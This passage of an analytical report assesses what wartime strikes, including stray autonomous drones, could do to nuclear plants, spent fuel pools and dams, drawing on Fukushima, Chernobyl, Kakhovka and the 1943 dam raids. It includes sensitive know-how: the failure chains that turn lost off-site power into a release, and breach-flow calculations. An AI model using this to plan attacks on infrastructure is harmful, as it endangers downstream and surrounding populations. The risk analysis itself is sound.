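|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 32 MW | 51 tonnes an hour |
| 1 day | 14 MW | 22 tonnes an hour |
| 1 year | 0.8 MW | 1.3 tonnes an hour |
| 4 years | 0.2 MW | 0.3 tonnes an hour |

Suppose, with invented figures, that a reactor holds 300 tonnes of water at 50°C and that the fuel is in danger once 200 tonnes have boiled away. The crew would have about ten hours if cooling stopped a day after shutdown, and about four weeks if it stopped four years after shutdown. These are not predictions for any plant, because real reactors keep their water under pressure and vary in layout, but the time available does grow greatly after shutdown. Staff at Zaporizhzhia switched off the cooling pumps to save diesel in November 2026, but a crew at Bushehr or Barakah, where reactors are operating, could not do so for long.

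No iodine-131 is left in the fuel at Zaporizhzhia, because the four years since shutdown are more than 180 of its half-lives. But caesium-137 has a 30-year half-life, so about 91 per cent of it remains. A release there would pose little threat to people's thyroids, and iodine tablets would be pointless, but it could contaminate land for almost as long as a release from a running reactor. At Bushehr or Barakah, the fuel would also contain iodine-131, which could escape within hours.

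### How damage could become a release

After a station blackout, the pumps stop and the water around the fuel boils. Once the water level falls below the top of the fuel, steam reacts with the cladding, the zirconium alloy tubes that hold the fuel, and produces hydrogen and more heat. The cladding fails, the fuel melts, and caesium and iodine escape into the containment.

*Reducing the Danger from Fires in Spent Fuel Pools*, by the Princeton researchers von Hippel and Schoeppner, describes the meltdowns at Fukushima. In two of the three reactors that melted down, pressure stretched the bolts holding down the top of the containment. Hydrogen leaked into the surrounding buildings and exploded. Even so, the containments and buildings held back about 98 per cent of the caesium in the three reactors.

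A weapon that broke through the containment could remove its protection at the start. In *IAEA Director General Grossi's Statement to UNSC on Situation in Iran* (2025), Grossi told the UN Security Council that a direct hit on Bushehr could cause a "very high release", and that cutting the plant's power lines could cause a meltdown and a "high release". At worst, he said, either would require evacuation, sheltering or iodine tablets at distances from a few to several hundred kilometres, and perhaps restrictions on food.

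Grossi gave nearly the same warning about Barakah after the drone strike there, according to World Nuclear News' *Grossi warns at Security Council against attacks on nuclear plants*. This time he said that losing the power lines could "increase the likelihood" of a meltdown, which is better wording because a plant without grid power still has its generators, as Barakah did. His remark about Bushehr in Fox News' *UN nuclear chief warns strike near Iran nuclear plant risks reddest line* was also conditional. He said dispersion is very likely "if you get to the core of the reactor".

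Spent fuel pools can be dangerous even when the reactor isn't running. If the water boils away or drains out and nobody replaces it, the cladding can catch fire. A pool outside the containment has only an ordinary building around it.

Dry casks pose much less risk. Air cools them without pumps or water, and their fuel is usually years old. A cask typically holds a few dozen fuel assemblies (bundles of fuel rods), while one pool at Fukushima held 1,331. A weapon that broke a cask open could scatter fragments and dust around the site, but the fuel gives off too little heat to drive most of its caesium into the air.

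The ruined reactor under the damaged shelter at Chernobyl still contains more than 520 PBq of radioactivity, according to *Chornobyl radiation spikes are not due to military vehicles disturbing soil* (2022). After 40 years, the main risk is probably that a collapse would raise radioactive dust, which would be bad for workers and the surrounding zone but far less severe than the 1986 accident.

Some nuclear sites contain very little that could spread. Israel's attacks in June 2025 destroyed much of Iran's uranium enrichment site at Natanz, but radiation levels outside the site stayed normal. Grossi said the main concern inside was chemical toxicity. Enrichment plants handle uranium that has not been in a reactor, so they lack the caesium and iodine that make spent fuel dangerous. The research reactor at Arak, which was also attacked, contained no nuclear material. The consequences of attacking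 a nuclear site can therefore range from a chemical hazard indoors to an evacuation across a border.

### What one small drone could cause

Grossi has warned the Security Council about a direct hit without giving the size of the weapon. He was describing the worst case, and he has not claimed that any small drone could cause it.

Of the possible causes of a release, loss of off-site power is the one that a small drone could most plausibly start. Barakah is the proof, since a single drone put a reactor on emergency diesels. For that to become a large release, several more things would have to go wrong:

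- The diesel generators fail or run out of fuel.
- Engineers cannot reconnect the grid or bring in other pumps before too much water boils away.
- The containment leaks or bursts after the fuel melts.

To cause a release by direct impact, a drone would have to penetrate a containment designed to withstand severe accidents and then do more damage inside than the emergency cooling could handle. One small drone is very unlikely to do this. A heavy missile or a series of strikes could do far more damage, and autonomous weapons are not limited to small drones.

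A drone strike could start a fire in a spent fuel pool only if it caused a serious loss of water or cooling and staff then failed to refill the pool. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American plants, has repeatedly judged pool fires too unlikely to justify expensive changes. But its main study after Fukushima examined earthquakes, and von Hippel and Schoeppner point out that its cost-benefit analysis left out terrorism. Pool fires therefore can't be assumed to be as unlikely in a war.

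War also weakens several layers of defence at once. The Insider reports that Zaporizhzhia spent nearly three weeks on diesel generators in August and September 2026 and that the IAEA knew of no new diesel deliveries since March. Since 25 September only four generators have started automatically when the grid fails, and staff have to start the others. If a stray drone cut the power there, the plant would have less diesel in reserve and would rely more on its staff, though they would have far more time to respond.

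### Chernobyl and Fukushima as yardsticks

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no modern containment. It held about 74,000 PBq of radioactive material, and about 15 per cent escaped, most of it short-lived, according to *Chornobyl radiation spikes are not due to military vehicles disturbing soil*. Caesium-137 made up only 85 PBq, less than 1 per cent of the release, but it is a large part of the reason people still can't live in much of the area.

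The three damaged reactors at Fukushima released between 6 and 20 PBq of caesium-137. *Caesium fallout in Tokyo on 15th March, 2011* (2019) puts this at 1.2 to 6.6 per cent of the caesium-137 in the reactors. Of the released caesium, 22 per cent fell on land, in 15 prefectures including Tokyo. Wind carried most of the rest over the Pacific. Zaporizhzhia is far inland, so an equal release there would probably put more caesium on soil.

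About 30 plant workers and firefighters died within months of the Chernobyl explosion, most of them from radiation. Thousands of people who were children at the time later developed thyroid cancer, largely because they drank milk containing iodine-131. Most survived, because thyroid cancer is usually treatable. Von Hippel and Schoeppner say that no member of the public died promptly from high radiation doses at Chernobyl or Fukushima. They cite projections of tens of thousands of eventual cancer deaths from Chernobyl and perhaps a thousand from Fukushima.

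Those projections multiply small doses by large populations, assuming that even a tiny dose carries a proportionate risk. Researchers can't check them by counting cases, because the extra cancers would be too few to detect among the millions that occur anyway.

Much higher figures need scrutiny. *Health effects of radioactive contaminated dust*, a study of hypothetical accidents in Ukraine, gives Chernobyl's death toll as more than 200,000 and its total dose as 80,000 person-sieverts. A person-sievert is one sievert of dose to one person, or a thousandth of a sievert to each of a thousand people. At the usual estimate of about 5 per cent extra risk of fatal cancer per sievert, 80,000 person-sieverts would cause about 4,000 deaths. The study's two figures are therefore inconsistent, and its death toll is the outlier.

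The same study uses a year of weather records to track where air would travel in the three days after an explosion at any or all of Ukraine's nuclear plants. The results help show which countries should be ready to measure fallout. But the study assumes an explosion that releases radioactive particles, which is the hardest part to justify for Zaporizhzhia, where the reactors have been off for four years.

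### The pool fire that nearly happened

The largest estimates of a possible release are for spent fuel, and they draw heavily on what happened in one pool at Fukushima. When the earthquake struck in March 2011, Unit 4 was shut down for maintenance and its entire core was in the pool with older fuel. The pool held about 900 PBq of caesium-137, more than ten times what Chernobyl released. Four days after the earthquake, a hydrogen explosion blew off the building's roof and walls.

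The fuel was giving off about 2 megawatts of heat. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States calculated that this would bring the water close to boiling in about three days and then evaporate about 80 tonnes of it a day. After 16 days the top half of the fuel would be out of the water, the cladding would burn, and nearly all the caesium would escape into the open air.

Tokyo Electric Power, which owned the plant, began pumping in water on 22 March. It had no direct way to measure the level until 12 April and wrongly concluded that it had filled the pool. The fuel stayed covered partly by luck, because about 600 tonnes of water leaked into the pool from the space above the neighbouring reactor, a space that workers had flooded for maintenance.

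Von Hippel and Schoeppner modelled what would have happened if 890 PBq had escaped over four days. They assumed people would have to leave wherever caesium-137 exceeded 1 megabecquerel per square metre (MBq/m²), roughly the level Japan used.

- With a fire starting on 9 April, the wind blows mostly out to sea and 5 per cent of the caesium lands on Japan. About 1.6 million people have to leave 4,300 square kilometres.
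- With a fire starting on 19 March, the wind blows towards Tokyo. About 35 million people have to leave 31,000 square kilometres.

The release is the same in both cases, but the second displaces more than 20 times as many people. The researchers call it a near-maximum case. It could have happened only if the earthquake had made the pool leak, because boiling alone would not have exposed the fuel so soon.

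A leaking pool leaves much less time to prevent a fire than one that boils dry. Lyman (2017), in *UCS in Science*, warns that fuel could catch fire within hours if an earthquake or attack drained a pool quickly. He was then the director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. The NRC's staff ruled out slow boiling as a cause of fire because the water would take more than 72 hours to fall to the fuel, and they did not think a plant could stay out of control for that long. Fukushima is a strong counterexample to that assumption, and so is any plant where engineers need a ceasefire before they can repair a power line.

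The size of the release also depends on how tightly the operator packs the fuel. American plants store several times as much fuel in their pools as the original designs allowed. In the NRC staff's study, a densely packed pool that lost its water could produce enough hydrogen to blow the building open and release up to 900 PBq. When the staff removed the older fuel from the model, there was too little hydrogen for an explosion, and at most 11 PBq leaked out. Moving fuel to dry casks after five years would therefore reduce the release about a hundredfold.

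### What could reach the Gulf cities

Researchers have modelled accidents at the Barakah and Bushehr nuclear plants, both on the Gulf coast. In *Spatiotemporal variation of radionuclide dispersion from nuclear power plant accidents*, Nabavi, Christoudias and colleagues (2023) assumed an accident at Barakah that released 22 PBq of caesium-137 and 192 PBq of iodine-131 over 24 hours. These amounts are upper estimates for the Fukushima release. They simulated the accident for every day of 2019 with four sets of weather data.

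Radioactive air reached southern Qatar after about 20 to 30 hours, and most of the fallout there came down within 80 hours. Fallout was heaviest in the colder months and in the thinly populated south. With some of the four sets of weather data, the typical deposit in the southeast exceeded 30 billionths of a gram of caesium-137 per square metre, or about 0.1 MBq/m². That amount would call for checks on food and soil but is well below the level at which Japan moved people out. In places, results differed by a factor of ten depending on which weather data were used.

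When the researchers moved the accident to Bushehr, less material reached Qatar in every season except spring.

In *Risks to Persian Gulf Cities from Spent Fuel Fires*, Spence and Ahmad (2021) assumed a far larger release. In their scenario, the pools are full and a fire drives out 75 per cent of the caesium in one of them, about 1,440 PBq at Barakah and 640 PBq at Bushehr. They simulated a fire at each plant for every day from 2010 to 2019, or 3,652 fires per plant.

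In over 10 per cent of simulated fires at Barakah, Doha received more than 1.5 MBq/m², according to an account of the results on Middle East Transparent. At that level, the population would probably have to leave. Dammam, Al-Hofuf and Manama were also among the cities most at risk. For fires at Bushehr, the city most at risk was Ahvaz in Iran, at 2 per cent. These percentages assume that a fire has already happened.

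The Barakah figure assumes 20 years of accumulated fuel, but the first reactor only joined the grid in August 2020. That means its pool contains at most about six years' worth, or 30 per cent of the assumed amount. A fire that released the same share of the pool's caesium-137 would emit around 430 PBq. This is still five times as much as Chernobyl released, though a pool with more space between its fuel assemblies is less likely to burn this way.

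Most of the apparent contradiction between the two Gulf studies comes from the size of the assumed release (the source term). Spence and Ahmad's Barakah release is about 65 times as large as the one Nabavi and colleagues used. In the same weather, fallout scales in proportion to the release, so a deposit of 0.1 MBq/m² would become about 6.5 MBq/m², well above the evacuation level.

The Gulf states get most of their drinking water by desalinating seawater. IntelliNews' *Second attack on Iran's Bushehr nuclear power station* warns that fuel and cooling water from Bushehr could contaminate the shallow Gulf, where about a hundred desalination plants draw their water. It also describes a Russian planning exercise in which the plume usually headed across the Gulf, though it took different paths in other exercises.

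Contamination of the Gulf's water would depend heavily on the size of the release. The Gulf averages about 35 metres deep. As a rough calculation, if 0.1 MBq of caesium-137 fell on each square metre and mixed evenly to the bottom, each litre of seawater would contain about 3 becquerels, below the World Health Organization's drinking-water guidance level of 10. At 6.5 MBq/m², each litre would contain nearly 190. Desalination removes much of the caesium, but concentrations near the surface would be several times higher before the fallout mixed downwards, and a direct spill near an intake could raise them further. Operators would probably shut their intakes until they had measurements. In cities with only a few days of stored water, the shutdown could cause a crisis even if the water later proved safe.

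### Why the estimates are so far apart

| Event or scenario | Caesium-137 released | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NRC staff, pool with older fuel removed | 7 PBq | 120,000 people displaced |
| Fukushima reactors, 2011 | 6–20 PBq | 22% fell on land |
| Nabavi and colleagues, Barakah reactor accident | 22 PBq | Up to roughly 0.1 MBq/m² in southeast Qatar |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 85 PBq | Lasting exclusion zone |
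| NRC staff, dense-packed pool | 330 PBq | 4.1 million displaced |
| Von Hippel and Schoeppner, Fukushima pool | 890 PBq | 1.6 to 35 million displaced |
| Spence and Ahmad, full pool at Barakah | 1,440 PBq | Doha above evacuation level in over 10% of fires |

People who expect local effects generally assume the containment survives. A comment under Devanney's *The Iran War and Barakah* draws on the engineer Herschel Specter's work to argue that any plume from an attack on Barakah is extremely unlikely, because modern reactors have large containments with wide safety margins and much of the radioactive material would stick to surfaces inside. A blog comment is a weak source, but the physical argument is sound if the containment survives, and it is supported by Fukushima, where 98 per cent of the caesium stayed inside.

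The argument doesn't cover a weapon that breaks the containment, or a spent-fuel pool outside it, and these cases worry people who expect large evacuations. Al Jazeera's *Missile strike risks to Middle East nuclear reactors* (2021) describes modelling by an analyst named Lisowski of an air strike that breaches the containment and releases the core, and of fires in normal and densely packed pools. The accompanying report warned that hundreds of thousands of people might have to leave for decades. The two camps differ most over whether they assume the fuel overheats inside a containment that mostly holds or burns in the open. Perhaps 2 per cent of the caesium gets out in the first case, and 75 per cent or more may get out in the second.

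Both sides can be right about different strikes. The local view is the better guide when a small drone cuts a power line at a plant with an intact containment, and the high estimates are better when a large missile drains a full spent fuel pool.

Evacuation estimates can differ widely even for the same spent fuel fire. Duluth Reader's *Government "Low-balls" Likelihood and Radiation Effects of Reactor Waste Fuel Fires* (2017) gives two estimates for a major pool fire at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC expected 3.46 million people to leave 12,000 square miles, while Princeton researchers expected 18 million to leave 39,000 square miles.

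Part of this gap comes from the weather models. The NRC's model sends the plume in a straight line and assumes the same weather everywhere, while the Princeton researchers used real wind and rain data. But they think an assumption about buildings is the more likely explanation for the gap in area.

American guidance recommends relocating people who would receive more than 20 millisieverts in the first year without any shelter. In the Peach Bottom study, the NRC's staff assumed that buildings would block 82 per cent of the radiation, so people had to move only if the outdoor dose exceeded 111 millisieverts. When von Hippel and Schoeppner raised their own threshold to reflect a similar assumption, their estimate of the relocation area roughly agreed with the NRC's.

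The choice between the thresholds is partly a value judgement. The NRC's assumption describes daily life reasonably well, since people spend most of their time indoors. But the official guidance is to ignore shielding, and governments under public pressure may well follow that stricter rule. The first thing to check when comparing two evacuation estimates is the dose at which people have to leave.

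Science & Global Security's *the fire next time* (2017) reports that the NRC expected thinning out the fuel in a pool to reduce the off-site cost of a fire by $125 billion, for about $50 million per pool. The NRC rejected the change because it multiplied the benefit by a very small probability of a fire. On these figures, thinning out a pool pays for itself if the chance of a fire there is above 1 in 2,500.

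*Economic Losses From a Fire in a Dense-Packed U.S. Spent Fuel Pool* (von Hippel and Schoeppner, 2017) puts the saving at about $2 trillion after changes such as counting losses beyond 50 miles and using a relocation threshold from Chernobyl. This lowers the break-even chance of a fire to 1 in 40,000, and a country at war can't be confident that its own chance is lower.

### Harm from evacuation

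Large evacuations prevent cancers but also cause deaths. Fukushima Prefecture has recognised more than 2,000 "disaster-related" deaths, from causes such as interrupted medical care and exhaustion. This exceeds the projection of about 1,000 cancer deaths from the accident that von Hippel and Schoeppner cite. Some of the disaster-related deaths followed the earthquake and tsunami rather than the nuclear evacuation, but many of the dead were elderly people who had left the area around the plant.

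Staying would have meant higher doses and more cancers, so whether leaving is safer depends on the person. At the usual risk estimate, a dose of 20 millisieverts adds about 1 in 1,000 to the chance of dying of cancer, often decades later. A young family can move fairly safely to avoid that dose. For a frail hospital patient, a long journey without proper care can be far more dangerous than receiving that dose over a year.

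In the NRC's estimates, the larger release from a spent fuel pool is 47 times the smaller one and displaces 34 times as many people, but it causes only about seven times as many cancer deaths, 20,000 compared with 3,000. One likely reason is that people are moved out of the worst areas before they receive most of the dose.

Japan's evacuation also sent people to the wrong places. *Krisenmanagement in Kerntechnischen Notfällen* (2025), a German study of the crisis, explains that officials drew the zones as circles around the plant, although wind and rain spread fallout unevenly. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, Japan had built a system called SPEEDI to forecast this spread, but leaders did not use it to plan the zones. SPEEDI's accuracy was limited, but models had predicted high radiation in Iitate, some 50 kilometres northwest of the plant. Officials set these predictions aside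 to avoid panic. A month later they extended the evacuation to Iitate because the yearly dose there exceeded 20 millisieverts.

Quick, well-chosen action can therefore reduce both kinds of harm. In *Modelling the effective dose to a population from fallout*, Isaksson, Tondel and colleagues (2019) conclude that the consequences of a release depend largely on what officials do soon afterwards. In the first days, officials may advise people to stay indoors, avoid local milk and, if the reactor was running, take iodine tablets, and may relocate them only where measurements justify it.

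Evacuation is harder in a war. Officials at Fukushima could send buses without worrying about attacks on them. Around Zaporizhzhia, drones have killed plant staff and damaged emergency equipment. A release there might be smaller and slower than one from a running reactor, but people would have less information when deciding whether to leave, and the roads would be more dangerous.

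## What a strike on a dam could do

Water from a broken dam can reach the nearest town in minutes, while a release from an overheated reactor usually takes hours or days to develop. But breaching a large dam is much harder than cutting off its electricity. Most recent strikes on dams have damaged transformers, gates or roads and left the reservoir in place. No published account identifies an autonomous weapon in any of these strikes.

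### How dams fail

A concrete gravity dam holds back water with its own weight. A concrete arch dam is thinner and curves upstream, so the water presses it against the rock on either side. Concrete does not wash away like soil, so these dams seldom fail gradually. They fail when a block slides or the rock underneath gives way, and a large section can then collapse at once.

An embankment dam is a bank of earth or rock, often with a clay core, and is vulnerable to erosion. Water can flow over the top and cut a channel, or seep through the bank and carry soil away from the inside. The resulting breach usually widens over minutes to hours.

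Large earth and concrete dams are very thick near the base. A small drone would probably leave a crater or scar that crews could repair. Transformers, power lines and turbine halls are far more fragile, and losing them cuts off electricity without releasing any water.

A strike can jam a dam's gate open or shut. A gate stuck open releases water only as fast as the opening allows. If the gate is stuck shut, there may be no flood until heavy rain or snowmelt fills the reservoir and water spills over the top of the dam. Many concrete dams can withstand that for a while, but an embankment dam may erode.

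### How much water a breach releases

The engineer David Froehlich published a widely used formula in *Peak Outflow from Breached Embankment Dam* (1995):

Q = 0.607 × V^0.295 × h^1.24

Q is the peak flow in cubic metres a second, V is the volume of water in the reservoir in cubic metres, and h is the depth of water above the bottom of the final breach, in metres. For a reservoir of 100 million cubic metres and a depth of 30 metres:

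- V^0.295 = 229
- h^1.24 = 68
- Q = 0.607 × 229 × 68, or about 9,400 cubic metres a second

At that rate the reservoir would empty in about three hours, but it would take longer because the flow is below its peak most of the time.

Doubling a reservoir's volume raises the peak flow by 23 per cent, but doubling its depth raises it by 136 per cent. Operators who expect an attack can therefore reduce the danger by lowering the water level. Bringing the example reservoir down to 20 metres and half its volume would cut the peak flow to about 4,700 cubic metres a second. Lowering the level also reduces the electricity the dam generates and the water available to farms and cities.

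The formula comes from limited statistics on past failures. *Peak outflow from a breached embankment dam* (Froehlich, 1989) used reliable data from 19 failures for an earlier version, and *Predicting Peak Discharge from Gradually Breached Embankment Dam* (Froehlich, 2016) used data from 41 for two newer models. The actual peak outflow can easily be half or twice the prediction. *A guide to breach prediction* describes more elaborate methods, including models that simulate the erosion itself, which engineers use to plan evacuations.

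Froehlich's formula applies only after an embankment dam has begun to breach. It does not estimate how likely a weapon is to start a breach, and a concrete dam that suddenly loses a section requires a different calculation.

### Why warning time decides how many people die

People can usually walk or drive out of a dam flood's path if they know it is coming. In 1988 the US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs many American dams, published a rule of thumb for estimating deaths, based on past disasters. With less than 15 minutes' warning, the estimate is half the people in the flood's path. With 15 to 90 minutes, it is the number of people raised to the power of 0.6. With more than 90 minutes, it is 2 in every 10,000 people. For a town of 10,000, the three estimates are 5,000, about 250 and 2 deaths.

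The rule is crude, and later methods also factor in how deep and violent the flood is. But two dam failures show the same pattern. The Malpasset arch dam in France collapsed without warning on a December night in 1959, and its 50 million cubic metres of water killed more than 400 people. The Teton embankment dam in Idaho released about six times as much water in 1976, but only 11 people died. Workers had seen leaks that morning, and the authorities had begun warning people downstream over an hour before the dam gave way.

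An accidental strike could leave people with very little warning. If a flood travels at 4 metres a second, it reaches a town 5 kilometres away in about 21 minutes. If the dam's staff need 10 minutes to understand what has happened and find a working telephone, the town has 11 minutes' warning, which puts it in the worst category. Whoever launched the weapon can't warn anyone, because they don't know where it has gone.

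An embankment may give people more time, since damage can take hours to become a breach. But someone has to inspect the damage, and staff at a dam near the front may be sheltering or gone. After a drone hits an embankment, it is sensible to warn people downstream before anyone knows how serious the damage is.

### The German dams in 1943

On the night of 16 May 1943, 19 British bombers set out to attack dams in western Germany with a bomb designed for that purpose, and eight did not return. They breached the Möhne and Eder, both masonry gravity dams. The Sorpe, an embankment dam, was hit but held.

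The Möhne reservoir held roughly 130 million cubic metres, a little more than in the worked example, and the flow through the gap peaked at close to 9,000 cubic metres a second. The floods killed about 1,300 to 1,600 people, more than half of them foreign prisoners and forced labourers. Many of those prisoners and labourers were in a camp in the valley below the Möhne and had little chance to escape.

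The raids show that aircraft can breach large dams and that a breach can kill many people downstream. They are a poor guide to what a stray drone would do, because the British had spent months developing a heavy weapon and training crews to use it. Modern missiles can be powerful too, and an autonomous one would threaten a dam more seriously than the small drones common in Ukraine.

### The destruction of the Kakhovka dam

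The Kakhovka dam, an earth embankment with concrete sections, crossed the lower Dnipro in southern Ukraine. Russian troops seized it in the first days of the 2022 invasion. The dam broke between 2 and 3 a.m. on 6 June 2023, emptying one of the largest reservoirs in Europe.

Ukraine accused a Russian brigade of blowing up the dam to hinder a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and Russia blamed Ukraine. Some engineers suggested that earlier war damage and an unusually high reservoir may have brought the dam down without a new attack.

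The evidence suggests that Russian forces blew up the Kakhovka dam. Norwegian seismologists recorded signals consistent with a blast on the night it collapsed, and Russian forces controlled access to it. RFE/RL's *In Wake Of Kakhovka Dam Burst Disaster, Nature Is Reclaiming Land* reports that investigations found Russian troops had probably placed explosives, which the Kremlin denies. Earlier damage may still have weakened the dam. Ukrainian forces had repeatedly fired on the road across it in 2022, though the dam held.

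If the investigators are right, whoever breached the Kakhovka dam meant to release the water, so it is not an example of a weapon going astray. The breach of the Kozarovychi dam near Kyiv was also deliberate. Ukrainian forces broke it in February 2022 to slow the Russian advance, flooding more than 2,800 hectares.

Nobody has a reliable count of the dead at Kakhovka. Russian authorities reported 59 deaths, while health workers in Oleshky, a town on the Russian-held bank, estimated 200 to 300 there alone. The higher estimate is plausible because Russia controlled both the town and the official count, but outsiders could not check it. Many people in low-lying towns downstream had time to leave, because the water kept rising for more than a day. But the Russian-appointed mayor of nearby Nova Kakhovka at first denied that anything had happened to the dam.

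The Kakhovka flood covered 620 square kilometres in four regions, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Two years after Ukraine's Kakhovka HPP catastrophe, this is what's happening now* (2025). The Kyiv Independent reports that the reservoir lost 90 per cent of its water and 700,000 people faced shortages. It also reports that nearly 20 cubic kilometres of water were released. The reservoir holds only about 18 when full, so the figure is either too high or includes water that the river kept supplying.

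Downstream, the flood polluted water and farmland and killed thousands of fish. Upstream, the exposed reservoir bed recovered faster than many people expected. In *Natural processes in the area of the former Kakhovske reservoir*, Vyshnevskyi and Shevchuk found an average of about 30 willow and poplar seedlings per square metre at the end of the first year. By mid-2025, some willows were over 5 metres tall.

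Estimates of the new forest's size differ. The Kyiv Independent gave 1,600 square kilometres after a year, about three-quarters of the old reservoir. Hubareva, writing for a group that studies the war's environmental effects, describes a map based on satellite data and fieldwork. It shows floodplain vegetation on about 860 square kilometres, or 40 per cent of the reservoir. The map is probably more accurate. Hubareva also reports that the dust storms and desert some people had feared did not appear.

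The recovery does not undo the damage. *Ecological and structural transformation of floodplain forests of Khortytsia island* (Lisovets, Ivanchenko and Lisovets, 2025) describes how the loss of the reservoir has also changed older forests at its upper end. According to UAnimals' *A forest found nowhere else in Ukraine*, some Ukrainians want to rebuild the dam and restore the reservoir, while others want to keep the returning Velykyi Luh, the floodplain that the reservoir had flooded. Scientists planned to measure the trees and their carbon again in autumn 2026.

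### Cooling water for the Zaporizhzhia plant

The reservoir also supplied the cooling pond at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, about 120 kilometres upstream of the dam. After the breach, the reservoir soon fell too low for the plant to pump from it. A dyke kept the pond from draining with the reservoir, and the IAEA expected the pond's water to last for several months.

The reactors had already stopped producing electricity, so only their decay heat had to be removed. Plant staff drilled 11 wells, which together supply about 250 cubic metres of water an hour, enough to cool the shut-down reactors and their spent fuel.

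The wells could not cool a working plant. One reactor of this size produces about 2,000 megawatts of waste heat at full power, and removing it all by evaporation would take around 3,000 tonnes of water an hour, 12 times what the wells provide. If a plant lost its reservoir while running, operators would have to shut the reactors down and rely on whatever water was on site while decay heat was still high. A separate pond or wells drilled in advance would give them much more time.

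Dams and nuclear plants can also share an electricity grid. In March 2024 a Russian attack with more than 60 drones and about 90 missiles started a fire at the Dnipro hydroelectric station, upstream of the nuclear plant. The plant's main external power line failed the same night and came back several hours later, according to Millennium Post's *Russia attacks Ukrainian electrical power supply including country’s major hydroelectric plant*. The dam held, so the attack threatened the plant's off-site power but not its water supply.

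### Strikes on dams in 2025 and 2026

The Merowe dam on the Nile in Sudan is the clearest case of drones cutting off a dam's electricity. In January 2025 drones damaged transformers there for the second time in a week and blacked out several cities, according to allAfrica's *Sudan: Drone Strikes Hit Dam Causing Power Cuts Across Northern Sudan*. No one reported a flood. Sudan's army blames the attack on the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary group it is fighting. In IOL's *Power outages in Sudan after drone attack on major dam*, the army calls the weapons "suicide drones", which indicates that they exploded on impact but not how they found the transformers.

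The same damage would have much worse effects now. Drones have hit 15 Sudanese substations since early October 2026 and shut down the country's largest thermal power station. *Sudan’s power grid nears collapse* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites an electricity company employee who says the Merowe dam now provides more than 70 per cent of Sudan's electricity. Hospitals, water pumps and irrigation depend on that electricity, so a strike on the dam's transformers could kill people even if it released no water.

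Ukraine's security service says Russia has targeted 11 hydroelectric plants since October 2025. On 14 April 2026 Russian aircraft dropped six guided glide bombs at the Pechenihy dam in Kharkiv region. Four hit the ground near the dam's hydraulic works and two fell in the water, but they did not damage the dam, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia targets critical dam in Kharkiv Oblast with glide bombs, governor says*. The Ukrainian military thought the timing was deliberate, because spring floodwater had filled the reservoir. Glide bombs normally steer to coordinates chosen before release, so there is no sign that software picked the target in this attack.

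On 26 November 2026 a Russian strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia stopped all traffic across the Dnipro station's dam. UA.News' *Zaporizhzhia closed the DniproHES dam following a Russian strike* (2026) reports damage to transport infrastructure in the district but not to the dam.

Russia has had the most trouble with water at the Belgorod reservoir, near the Ukrainian border. Strikes in October 2025 damaged the spillway and let water out uncontrollably. Streets with about 1,000 residents were at risk, and officials organised an evacuation, but a month later they declared the dam safe, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. More strikes in July 2026 caused another release, but no settlement flooded. *Russia says Ukrainian attacks damage Belgorod dam equipment* (Teslova, 2026) reports that the regional authorities blame Ukrainian shelling and warn that a larger breach could affect thousands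 of people. Their account is one-sided, and they have not published evidence about how the weapons were guided.

| Dam and date | Electricity | Water | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merowe, January 2025 | Blackouts in several cities | No flood reported | Exploding drones, guidance not public |
| Belgorod, October 2025 | No loss reported | Uncontrolled release, evacuation | Not public |
| Pechenihy, April 2026 | No loss reported | No release | Guided glide bombs |
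| Belgorod, July 2026 | No loss reported | Uncontrolled release, no settlement flooded | Shelling, according to Russian officials |

Pakistan's military said Indian fire damaged the Noseri dam, part of the Neelum-Jhelum hydroelectric project, during the fighting of May 2025. India called the claim a fabrication. The power station's long closure is not evidence of a strike, because a tunnel failure had already put it out of service. Geo News' *$5 billion Neelum-Jhelum hydropower project to remain 'offline' until 2028* (2026) attributes the closure to that failure.

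Some headlines about attacks on "reservoirs" in Iran refer to water tanks. TRT World's *US-Israeli attacks target water reservoir in southwestern Iran* (2026) relays an Iranian report of a strike on a reservoir of 10,000 cubic metres, a ten-thousandth of the volume in the worked example. In June 2026 Iranian media reported the destruction of two tanks serving at least 20,000 people. Losing them could leave those people short of drinking water but could not cause a flood like the one at Kakhovka.

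Weapons experts identified fragments in photographs of the June strike as parts of a GBU-39, an American-made precision bomb that Israel and some Gulf states also own. One of the experts, Trevor Ball, said someone might have targeted the building by mistake but "a munition error is very unlikely", according to The Indian Express' *Geneva Convention violated?* (2026). If he is right, any mistake was made before launch, as it was at the school in Minab.

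Iranian officials also say the war badly damaged more than 7,000 megawatts of generating capacity. According to Anadolu Agency's *İran'da, ABD-İsrail saldırılarında elektrik santrallerinin*, they did not say where, so it is unclear whether this included any hydroelectric stations.

In November 2026, the New York Times examined whether some of Iran's dams provide power and water to underground missile bases. A researcher had noticed that a map of bombed missile sites resembled his map of at least 533 dams. The link remains unproven, according to Israel National News' *Iran's secret missile network may be hidden behind massive dam projects*. The New York Times also corrected a photo caption to say that strikes had occurred near the Karun-4 dam but had not hit it, according to Tehran Times' *Manufacturing consent to bomb civilian infrastructure* (2026).

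The resemblance between the maps is weak evidence. Dams and underground bases both tend to be in mountains, so they could be close together without being connected. But an analyst who accepted the theory might record a dam in a targeting database as part of a missile base, and targeting software could pass the error on, as Maven reportedly did with the school in Minab.

An autonomous weapon would more likely cause damage like that at Merowe, because a target profile for transformers or trucks would also match transformers beside a dam or trucks on the road along its crest. The dam would probably hold, unless the weapon was much larger than most drones or the strike also disabled the gates during high water.

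## Strikes on nuclear forces and their command systems

A drone strike on a warning radar does not cause a flood or release radioactive material, but it can alarm a nuclear-armed government. Nuclear deterrence depends on being able to retaliate after an attack, so a government that has just lost a radar, several bombers or a communications centre may suspect that the attacker is trying to take that ability away, even if the attacker only wanted to stop air raids.

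### How a conventional attack can look like disarmament

An enemy who wanted to disarm a nuclear state would try to disable its radars, cut its communications, destroy its bombers on the ground and find its mobile missiles and submarines. An enemy would also have reasons to do all of these things in a conventional war.

*Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), by James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is the best-known account of how this overlap could turn a conventional war between the United States and Russia or China into a nuclear war.

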